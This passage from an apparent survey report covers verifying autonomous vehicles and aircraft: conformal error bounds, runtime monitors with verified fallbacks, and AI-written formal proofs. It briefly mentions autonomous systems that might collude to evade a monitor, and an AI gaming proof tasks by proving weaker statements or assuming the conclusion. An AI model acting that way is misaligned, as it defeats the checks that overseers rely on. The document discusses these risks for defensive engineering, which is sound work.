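Conformal prediction is much less useful for very rare failures, because it doesn't avoid the problem of test length. To get an error bound that a new run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding, the team would need at least 999,999 test runs. With that minimum, the bound would be the largest error in any of them.

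If the network makes large errors only in certain places, a single limit for the whole run is also looser than necessary everywhere else. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate limit for each. They tested this in a simulation of Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The resulting sets of possible positions were 21 per cent smaller in total than those from the best earlier method. Of 2,000 further runs, 95.2 per cent stayed within the error limits.

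Geng and colleagues also analysed a tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. With 95 per cent confidence, the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls. The calculation covered five seconds of driving and took 212 hours, mainly because the controller always steers fully left or fully right, which creates many branches. They limited the work by merging similar branches. When they allowed only 25 branches at a time, the analysis took 49 hours but guaranteed a distance of only 9 centimetres.

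The 95 per cent depends on exchangeability, which means that the test runs and the new run could have come in any order with equal probability. If all 99 test runs were on dry days and the next is in rain, its error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the limit of 0.4 metres is no longer guaranteed. In the Mountain Car study, Geng and colleagues trained the network on unblurred images and then blurred the images in all the runs used to set and check the limits. This shows that a team can allow for a known problem without retraining the network, but it does not test a problem that appears only after the limits are set.

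A guarantee proved for one set of conditions can fail badly in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues built a model from measured errors and proved that a simulated vehicle would reach its target at least 58 per cent of the time. They then shifted the vehicle's estimates of where the target was. The vehicle succeeded in every run under the original conditions, but in only about half with a shift of 2.45 units in an area 12 units wide, and in 2.5 per cent with a shift of 3 units.

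Peper and colleagues propose checking whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment by collecting new data there. Their method calculates the probability that the new error rates lie within the ranges the proof assumed. This probability was between 65 and 78 per cent for four sets of runs in the original conditions and zero for all ten shifted ones. This is a useful warning, but the researchers excluded smaller shifts, where a team would most need help, because they could not classify them clearly. The check also used 1,000 new runs in each environment, so a team would have to test the vehicle again before moving it to a new place.

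### Systems driven by foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. Developers now use foundation models such as OpenVLA and Alpamayo 1 to control robots and vehicles. Measured error rates and conformal limits don't depend on a network's internal structure, so in principle they also work for models of this size.

However, both methods compare an estimate with a true value, such as the distance from a centre line. OpenVLA outputs movements directly and need not produce an estimate. A team would have to judge the movements instead, which requires defining an acceptable movement for every situation. The written instructions OpenVLA receives are another source of variation, so error rates measured while a robot arm picks up cups may not apply when someone asks it to pass a knife.

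In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a design that avoids having to prove a foundation model correct. They argue that formal verification of large foundation models faces severe problems of scale and specification. In their design, the foundation model helps to build an explicit description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, moving left", with a measure of uncertainty and the conditions under which the description is reliable. Conventional software, which engineers can verify, then plans from this description, so the foundation model does not control the vehicle. A simpler controller takes over if a monitor detects danger.

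This October 2026 proposal is a research agenda. Its open problems include the accuracy of such descriptions and how to combine different kinds of evidence. It builds on the methods above, including error limits that depend on the vehicle's state and separate error rates for different conditions. Researchers have demonstrated those methods on taxiing aircraft, Mountain Car and small racing cars, but not in traffic.

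The design also requires developers to give up direct control by the foundation model, the feature that makes systems like OpenVLA simple to train. In return, they can prove properties of much more of the system. They could prove, for instance, that the planner brakes for every pedestrian in the description. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian out of that description, the proof still holds, but the car may not brake. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty, and want each component to report when its output is uncertain. That would help with a blurred figure at the roadside, but not with a pedestrian whom the model classifies, with high confidence, as part of a poster.

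## Runtime monitors with a verified fallback

If engineers cannot prove that a learned controller is safe, they can use runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the vehicle in operation and hands control to a trusted fallback when a safety limit is near. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which goes back to *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), from the Software Engineering Institute. An unverified primary controller normally drives. If the monitor finds that a command could lead to danger, a switch passes control to the fallback, which is simple enough to verify.

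*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but a small verified component stops it from adding, changing or deleting any. They then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gets the order wrong or misses its deadline, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whatever faults the fast program contains.

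A monitor only needs to check whether the fallback could still recover after a steering command is carried out. It does not need to determine whether the command itself is correct, and often cannot. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler one derived from the Boeing 747's. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

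### What engineers have to prove

A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore separate the states that break no safety rule from the smaller set in which the vehicle can also avoid breaking one later. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in the smaller set. If *S* is that set, engineers must prove two things:

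1. From every state in *S*, the fallback can bring the vehicle to safety without an accident, even after the longest delay before it takes effect.
2. The monitor passes a command only if the vehicle will still be in *S* at the next check.

A vehicle that starts in *S* is therefore still in *S* at the next check and, by the same argument, at every later check. If the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over while it can still succeed. The proof requires no assumptions about the primary controller, so it remains valid if developers retrain or replace the network.

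The braking rule for a stationary obstacle defines such a set. At 20 metres per second, the fallback needs a gap of 44.3 metres, which allows half a second for the brakes to take effect. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the primary controller can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car could be 2 metres closer and slightly faster by the next check, so the monitor has to step in at 47.1 metres. With only two checks a second, it would have to do so at 58.5 metres.

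Engineers may be unable to calculate *S* in advance for a complicated vehicle. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback at every check to determine whether it ends in a safe condition, such as a stopped car or an aeroplane circling in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

### The following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its best-known rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

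*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*_min) − *u*²/(2*b*_max)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes up to *ρ* seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b*_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the rule sets *d* to zero.

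Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 metres per second squared. The four terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, so *d* is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must respond within *ρ* seconds and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and when it first does, it is exactly large enough for this response to prevent a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat this argument for each new dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of the same rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

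The table shows what happens to a car that keeps a gap of 40.4 metres when one of the assumptions is wrong.

| Actual conditions | Gap needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 40.4 m | none |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 5.0 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m | 16.1 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 18.4 m |
| Front car stops dead in a crash | 65.4 m | 25.0 m |
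| Rear car on ice, braking at 1.5 m/s²; front car on dry road | 132.3 m | 91.9 m |
| Both cars on ice, braking at 1.5 m/s² | 23.9 m | none |

If the rear car brakes at 3 instead of 4, it can hit the stationary front car at 10.5 metres per second. The last two rows show that a difference in grip between the cars is more dangerous than ice itself. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many causes of such differences, including slopes, bends, overheated brakes and new tyres on the car in front. It also warns that conditions can change during braking.

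Measuring grip may not solve the problem. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that uses a learned component to estimate the front car's grip. The dangerous error is underestimating that grip, because the monitor then overestimates the front car's stopping distance. If the monitor uses a *b*_max of 5 when the true value is 8, it accepts a gap of 25.4 metres, which is 15 metres too short.

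If the sensors miss the front car, the monitor applies the rule to the next car they detect. If that car is 100 metres ahead, the monitor does not trigger braking. The sensors may also detect a car too late. If they first report a stationary car at 50 metres, it is already inside the 65.4 metres the rule requires, and the rear car could hit it at up to 11 metres per second.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the rule itself. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but they can collide before then if the rear car is faster and has better brakes. Suppose the rear car approaches at 30 m/s, holds that speed for half a second before responding, and then brakes at 8 m/s². The front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula requires a gap of 21.3 metres, but the cars need 23.5 metres to avoid touching while both are still moving. The original proof did not cover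 this case because it assumed that the front car had the better brakes, so Koopman and colleagues added a term for it.

Engineers could protect against most of these errors by assuming the worst case. Treating every car ahead as able to stop instantly raises the gap to 65.4 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to work, into many narrow subsets, each with its own limits and proof. The car would need long gaps only on icy hills, but it would have to recognise when it was on one.

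### Checking each planned path

RSS checks a few distances at a time, whereas online verification checks the whole path a car is about to take. The verifier uses reachability analysis to calculate everywhere other road users could be during the next few seconds, and accepts the path only if it avoids all of those places. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 15 metres per second. Two seconds later, it could have stopped after 14 metres by braking at 8 metres per second squared, or covered 36 metres by accelerating at 3 metres per second squared. The verifier has to treat the whole stretch between those two positions as occupied. If the speed limit is 15 metres per second and the verifier assumes that drivers obey it, the stretch ends at 30 metres.

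*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives of this approach with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. But Pek, a roboticist, later concluded that online verification was not yet ready for autonomous vehicles. The methods were too slow for planners that revise their paths 20 or more times a second, they could not rule out collisions after the end of the path, and many offered no alternative when a path failed the check.

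Pek, Koschi and Althoff addressed these problems in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) describes a version that checks each intended path and supplies a fallback for critical situations. It guarantees "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. The guarantee does not cover an accident caused by another driver running a red light. RSS has a similar limit, because a car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

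### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance in F-16 fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g. The primary controller here is the pilot, who, like a complex autonomous controller, cannot be formally verified.

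Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

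Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They found in a 1995 study that an intervention does not bother pilots if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the student's dive, the aircraft lost at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. One pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which they can do. They can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. The system stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speed, and when a part it depends on has failed.

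A newer system takes control gradually by mixing the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre and giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flight tests of the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The test pilot tried to break limits on height, acceleration and airspace, and the paper reports success in all 14 tests.

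The tests also revealed two differences between the mathematical model and the aircraft. The acceleration briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the real control system was more complex than the model. Near the height limits, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. Fourteen successes are encouraging, but they support only the claim that such a test fails less than about 19 per cent of the time. A human flew the VISTA in these tests, though an AI pilot can also fly it.

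### Shielding learned controllers

A shield is a monitor that blocks or changes the unsafe actions of a controller trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). It can also run during training to keep a real robot from destroying itself while it learns.

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a filter for a small aeroplane. The filter changes commands only when they would tilt the aircraft past its limits. The design also prevents the learned part from compensating for the filter's corrections as if they were errors, because the learned part and the filter could otherwise work against each other.

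Blocking unsafe actions does not always help. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares filters for drones that have learned to keep apart but receive poor satellite positions. One filter calculated the worst position consistent with the data and blocked actions that looked unsafe from there, but this produced no measurable improvement. Another gave the same worst-case position to the learned controller and let it choose the action, which reduced near-collisions by 90 per cent. The proposed explanation is that the blocking filter looked only one step ahead and disrupted manoeuvres the controller had learned to carry out over several steps.

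This is a strong result for practical safety, but it weakens the case for proof. The better filter leaves the final decision to the learned controller, so the Simplex argument no longer applies. A blocking filter that looked further ahead might have done better while keeping the guarantee.

Even the fallback can be a neural network if the monitor checks its plans. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a system is safe. The vehicle always keeps one complete plan that has passed the check, and follows it if the fallback proposes a plan that fails. In a case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided every collision, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. With this design, engineers have to verify the monitor and its model of the aircraft, but not the main controller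 or the fallback.

### How much testing a monitor can replace

Hobbs and colleagues argue that a monitor is generally easier to verify than the controller it supervises, and that engineers need not verify the monitor again when the controller changes. If they are right, developers can concentrate their evidence on a small part of the vehicle.

Suppose a learned controller gets a car into danger once in 10,000 miles, and the monitor and fallback fail in one dangerous situation in 1,000. The car then has an accident once in 10 million miles. Showing this directly takes about 30 million miles without an accident, while showing the two rates separately takes 30,000 miles for the controller and 2,995 dangerous situations for the monitor and fallback. After retraining the network, the developer would repeat only the 30,000 miles.

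This saving disappears if the team waits for the 2,995 situations to happen on the road, because collecting them would take 30 million miles. The team therefore has to create them on a test track or in simulation and show that they resemble the situations the controller really gets into. A retrained controller may also get into new kinds of danger that the team never staged.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller has made a mistake. If both rely on the same camera network, the monitor may miss the same pedestrian the controller misses. A monitor that fails in half of the dangerous situations would allow an accident every 20,000 miles. A separate radar reduces this problem, but heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

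Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that, if sensing systems fail independently, their approach can support a rate of one death in a billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving data instead of a billion hours on the road. If two independent systems each make a dangerous mistake in fewer than one hour in 32,000, both will be wrong in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. Testing one system against the one-in-32,000 limit takes about 95,000 hours. But if just one mistake in a hundred affected both systems, they would fail together about 300 times as often as the target allows. A data set of 100,000 hours is far too small to rule out shared mistakes that rare.

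The monitor must also be able to observe the hazard. It can measure height or distance fairly directly, and a weapon's monitor can block firing outside a permitted area. It is much harder to determine by measurement whether a person inside that area is a lawful target.

Finally, a safe fallback has to exist. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Hazards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. If separate monitors deal with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft may avoid the ground but cross the boundary. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

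Hobbs and colleagues accept that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller when they use a monitor. They advise against using a monitor where a simple controller would do, since the monitor adds parts that can fail and more evidence to collect. Zheng and colleagues likewise treat Simplex as a complement to testing and verification before release, and use failures found in testing to set the monitor's thresholds.

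### The cost of needless interventions

A monitor that intervenes too often can itself cause crashes. Suppose the monitor in the last example also brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles, ten times as often as a real danger occurs. If one in 10,000 of these needless stops leads to a rear-end crash, they cause one crash every 10 million miles, the same rate as the crashes that the monitor and fallback fail to prevent.

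Larger margins reduce missed dangers but increase false alarms, and the right balance depends on the vehicle. A warehouse robot can stop needlessly several times a day with little harm, but a fighter pilot flying low cannot tolerate needless interventions, so the F-16 system waits until the last 1.5 seconds. Better sensors and more accurate models can reduce both kinds of error but give engineers more to verify.

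### Testing the monitor

The companion to Tate and colleagues' volume says that engineers must verify the monitor and the switch by other means. It adds that a group of autonomous systems might collude to avoid detection, which a monitor designed for one vehicle could miss. Sha lists three things to verify: that faults in the primary controller cannot corrupt the simple parts, that those parts always run on time, and that they work despite every fault the engineers have allowed for. A formally verified kernel can isolate the simple parts from the primary controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that this matters because the guarantee is lost if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the fallback.

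Tests then have to check the numbers used in the proof. For the following-distance rule, the team would measure the longest response time with the computer fully loaded, because an extra half second adds 16 metres to the gap. It would measure braking on wet roads and in bends, with the most worn brakes and tyres the operator allows. It would also place obstacles in front of the real sensors in rain, glare and darkness, and count missed dangers and needless stops.

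The VISTA flights show the value of deliberately pushing against the limits, since ordinary flying might never have revealed the oscillation. The team should also feed the monitor false data, because a faulty attitude sensor could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system has to detect such a fault and stay inactive.

The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that runtime assurance requires additional verification and that the boundary of safe behaviour is hard to define. It still recommends using the method during tests, because testers can try more dangerous situations if the vehicle can recover by itself. Used this way, a monitor may increase the amount of testing the learned controller undergoes while reducing the risk of each test.

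## Proofs written by AI and the cost of verification

For decades, proof took so much expert labour that it made sense only for small programs that rarely changed. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) reports that seL4's developers spent about ten times as long proving their kernel correct as designing and writing it. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the developers of Dafny, a language for verified programs, reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Langley, a software engineer, recalls spending entire days on quite simple proofs and sometimes finding after many hours that the statement was false.

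Changes to the program add more work. If each change requires the experts to redo 5 per cent of the proof, 20 changes will take them as much work as the first proof did. A metro's control software may run unchanged for years, but a robotaxi company may release a new version every few weeks.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

AI can take over this labour because nobody has to trust the author of a proof. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication. Similarly, with proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, the author can find a proof by any method, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the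 model has to try again.

Langley adds that, in theory, any proof is enough if the statement it proves is correct. In practice, a badly organised proof is harder to repair after the code changes, and a very complicated one can use up the checker's memory.

The checker cannot determine whether the statement is the one people wanted. An AI could prove a weaker statement or add the conclusion as an assumption. The cryptography company Succinct looked for such tricks by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in a 2026 trial and found none. But Claude had also written the trusted base, the definitions and statements that the checker takes as given, and Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports honest mistakes there. Succinct now recommends writing that part by hand and using the AI only for proofs. Axiom, which verified circuits for two standard cryptographic functions, automatically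 checks for attempts by an AI to game the task, but still relies on people to review the specification.

### Turning tests into proofs

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied this division of labour on a large scale in October 2026. They began with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. These tests run a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs and record any crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short function that passes the input to the code being tested.

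The test for cJSON, a C library that reads data in the JSON text format, shows what it means to turn a test into a proof. Its entry point takes a string of bytes and uses the first four to choose options. It passes the rest to the parser, converts whatever data the parser returns back into text, and frees the memory. The fuzzer does this over and over, with one input each time. A proof keeps the same function but covers all the inputs at once:

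*For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover them all by using loop invariants, as in the B method. For a loop that skips spaces, the invariant might be that the current position is never past the end of the text.

Proof is better than random testing at exposing a fault that depends on one exact value. Suppose a parser stores the length of a name in 16 bits and reserves one byte more than that length. For a name of 65,535 characters, the sum wraps round to 0, so the parser reserves no memory and then writes 65,536 bytes. A fuzzer may never try a name of that length. A proof must show that the reserved space is large enough for every length, so it cannot succeed until this case is fixed.

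Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. In a few weeks, the project proved the no-crash statement for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A person reading one line a second would need almost six years to read them all, but only the checker has to read them.

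The statements are about compiled programs rather than source code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate the proofs, and nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification.

### The bugs that proof exposed

The work exposed hundreds of bugs, and Claude wrote fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The libraries had already been through OSS-Fuzz, so this is strong evidence that proof can find bugs that fuzzing misses.

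Anthropic also compared the two methods on seven planted bugs. Random tests missed five and proof missed none. The sample is small, and whoever plants the bugs can make them easy or hard for random tests to find. The result for proof depends less on the sample, because a sound checker cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Proof would miss a planted bug only if the bug did not violate the statement being proved, or if the model of the computer was wrong.

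Formal work can also find bugs that an AI misses when it reads the code. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes several that Claude Opus 4.8 missed in a review and the company later found while verifying parts of its Monad blockchain. Tolmach and Klaus cite the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who asked a newer model to formalise one of Anthropic's programs and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show whether the code is correct.

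### What a no-crash proof leaves out

A cJSON parser that rejected every text would satisfy the statement above, because the program would still exit normally. A parser that read 12 as 21 would also satisfy it, because the entry point never compares the parsed data with the original text. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break the implicit rules for how software should work and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

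The proofs also assume a particular computer, with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux, on which each program runs as a single thread with all its libraries built in. They do not cover timing errors between threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the same library would need a new proof there. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof, written by AI models with expert guidance, that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

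Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove, so the 239 proofs do not give a success rate. Some of the proved programs needed code changes first, so the guarantee does not cover their earlier versions.

If a proof does not extend to the compiled code, the software around the proved program can still contain errors. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that 105 million fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that supports programs written in Lean. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proof in general but takes little confidence from the phrase "formally verified" because people use it for very different things.

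### How far the cost has fallen

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that in 2025 Claude could complete many steps of a proof but needed an expert as "project manager". According to Zhang's *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026), the best specialised provers at first solved about 11 per cent of Verina's 189 problems, and the best general-purpose model solved 3.6 per cent. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly matched the specialised provers with a quarter as many revision attempts.

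Later projects report large savings in human labour. Theorem used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook on program proof from Rocq to Lean. This took about two person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years, or about 350 times less labour, but the statements already had proofs in Rocq. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, took on a harder case by verifying the borrow checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. The checker enforces rules about how programs share data. According to slides from Lean (2026), the work took 27 working days instead of an estimated five or six months, which is four or five times faster. Claude did the routine cases and repairs, but Sergey still had to devise new proof strategies.

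When AI writes the proofs, computing costs replace some of the labour costs. The best public figure comes from mathematics, where Anthropic's AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The run used about six billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this would cost about $300,000 at list prices. The mathematician in the headline had received £1 million for a five-year project. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after they began using a shared map of which statements depended on which.

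A large total cost of proof may be modest relative to the cost of writing the program. *Please measure verification burden* therefore proposes that developers report both costs and focus mainly on how the burden grows with program size. Cheaper tokens will eventually make very large programs affordable to prove if a program ten times as long costs ten times as much to prove, but they will help far less if it costs a thousand times as much.

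### Specifications written by AI

Automating proofs reduces only part of the work of verification. On New York's Canarsie line, refinement and interactive proof took 18 of the project's 55 person-months, while formal requirements took 28. If an AI had done all the refinement and proof, the project would still have needed 37 person-months. If it had also halved the work on requirements, the total would have fallen to 23. This supports Tolmach and Klaus's view that the bottleneck has moved to specification.

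AI writes specifications well when the task is short and clear. In CLEVER, a benchmark of programming exercises, an AI has to turn English descriptions into formal specifications. Claude Code wrote arguably valid ones for 98.8 per cent of the problems, according to a paper that ScienceToStartup summarised in May 2026. The benchmark's own scoring, which compares each answer with a reference specification, accepted 81.3 per cent. So even for short exercises, a person had to judge whether many of the specifications were right. Whole systems are much harder to model, and in the benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the AI-written models agreed with the code less than half the time.

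*Prover is the judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a larger project, in which AI agents wrote 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The tools proved all 49,280 proof obligations. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs, but gave strategic direction and reviewed the specifications against published standards. Three defects still got through. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme whose variants pack two, three or four bits into each number. The agent's code always packed two. The proof would have failed if the specification had required the correct packing for every variant.

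Anthropic avoided much of this risk by using existing specifications. It took the no-crash statements from the fuzz tests. Claude also proved zlib in the Linux kernel correct against requirements from a published internet standard.

Python was harder because it has no precise written definition. In practice, its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it met a formal description of CPython's behaviour. Anthropic then compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. The remaining differences, about 850, were all known special cases.

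In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November they had covered 16 per cent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Both projects needed a great many tests to show that the formal description matched the real program.

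### What carries over to autonomous vehicles

Much flight software is now small enough for AI-written proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk, though still expensive, target for available or emerging AI tools. The mission software of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter has fewer than 100,000 lines.

But the October proofs concern programs that read one input and exit. A flight controller runs until someone switches it off, usually performs several tasks at once, and has to finish each cycle on time. The statement to be proved would have to cover every sequence of sensor readings, and the formal model would have to include how long each instruction takes. Even a proof that the autopilot software never crashes wouldn't show that the aircraft stays in the air.

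Monitors and planners are better candidates because engineers can often state precisely what these components must do. In the earlier drone example, the planner's target height must never exceed 110 metres. A developer who improves the route search every week could have an AI prove each time that the planner still obeys that limit, instead of waiting for an expert.

AI can also prove that a new version of a program behaves like the old one. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Alcides Fonseca describes how an AI agent from the company Harmonic did this for a faster version of code in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Such a proof would help a vehicle developer use test miles driven with the old software as evidence for an update.

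Developers could also try to turn their simulator tests into proofs, but the results would apply only to the roads in the simulator. If proofs become easier to produce, the need for measurements may increase. With fifty proofs that each make three physical assumptions, a test team would have up to 150 conditions to check, and AI does not make a braking trial on a wet road much cheaper.

In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) argues that a better programming language cannot settle whether a specification suits its purpose, because that usually depends on how the software interacts with the outside world. A better prover cannot settle it either. VentureBeat reports in *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* that Theorem plans to expand into robotics, where its engineers will need models of motors, floors and people as well as code.

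Learned perception benefits least from AI-written proofs. The company SF-Tensor is formalising the low-level language of Nvidia's graphics processors to prove that programs running on them are correct. This could narrow the gap between the network that engineers verify and the calculation that the vehicle performs, a gap that Jia and Rinard exploited using rounding errors. But engineers would still have no specification of which camera images contain a pedestrian.

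## How regulators and military test offices count formal evidence

Developers can replace a required test with a cheaper proof only if the authority that requires the test accepts the substitution. Aviation authorities can accept it for conventional software under DO-333. For autonomous vehicles and weapons, the main rules let developers submit proofs as evidence but do not specify which tests a proof can replace.

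### The Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems treats formal verification as one source of evidence in an assurance case, alongside test results. The guidebook advises test teams but is not a directive. Its main listed benefits are greater confidence and earlier discovery of design flaws, and others include less rework and easier certification. It also lists three limits: specialised staff and tools are expensive, the computation can become too large for complex systems, and the method may not suit functions that interact with the physical world in complicated ways. The last limit applies to much of what an autonomous vehicle does.

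The guidebook credits some methods with reducing testing, but does not list this among the benefits of formal verification. Simulation can reduce the need for real-world tests, and surrogate platforms, which are cheaper vehicles that carry the same autonomy software, can reduce field testing. The guidebook also recommends code isolation, the separation of critical from noncritical software, because a change to noncritical software then needs only limited tests. A formally verified kernel such as seL4 can provide that isolation, so formal verification could reduce testing indirectly. The guidebook's sections on code isolation and formal verification do not refer to each other, but the one resource it recommends for formal verification is DARPA's HACMS programme, which built aircraft that run on seL4.

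The guidebook also acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible because many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends testing after the system enters service as well, with continuous monitoring and teams that try to make the system fail.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

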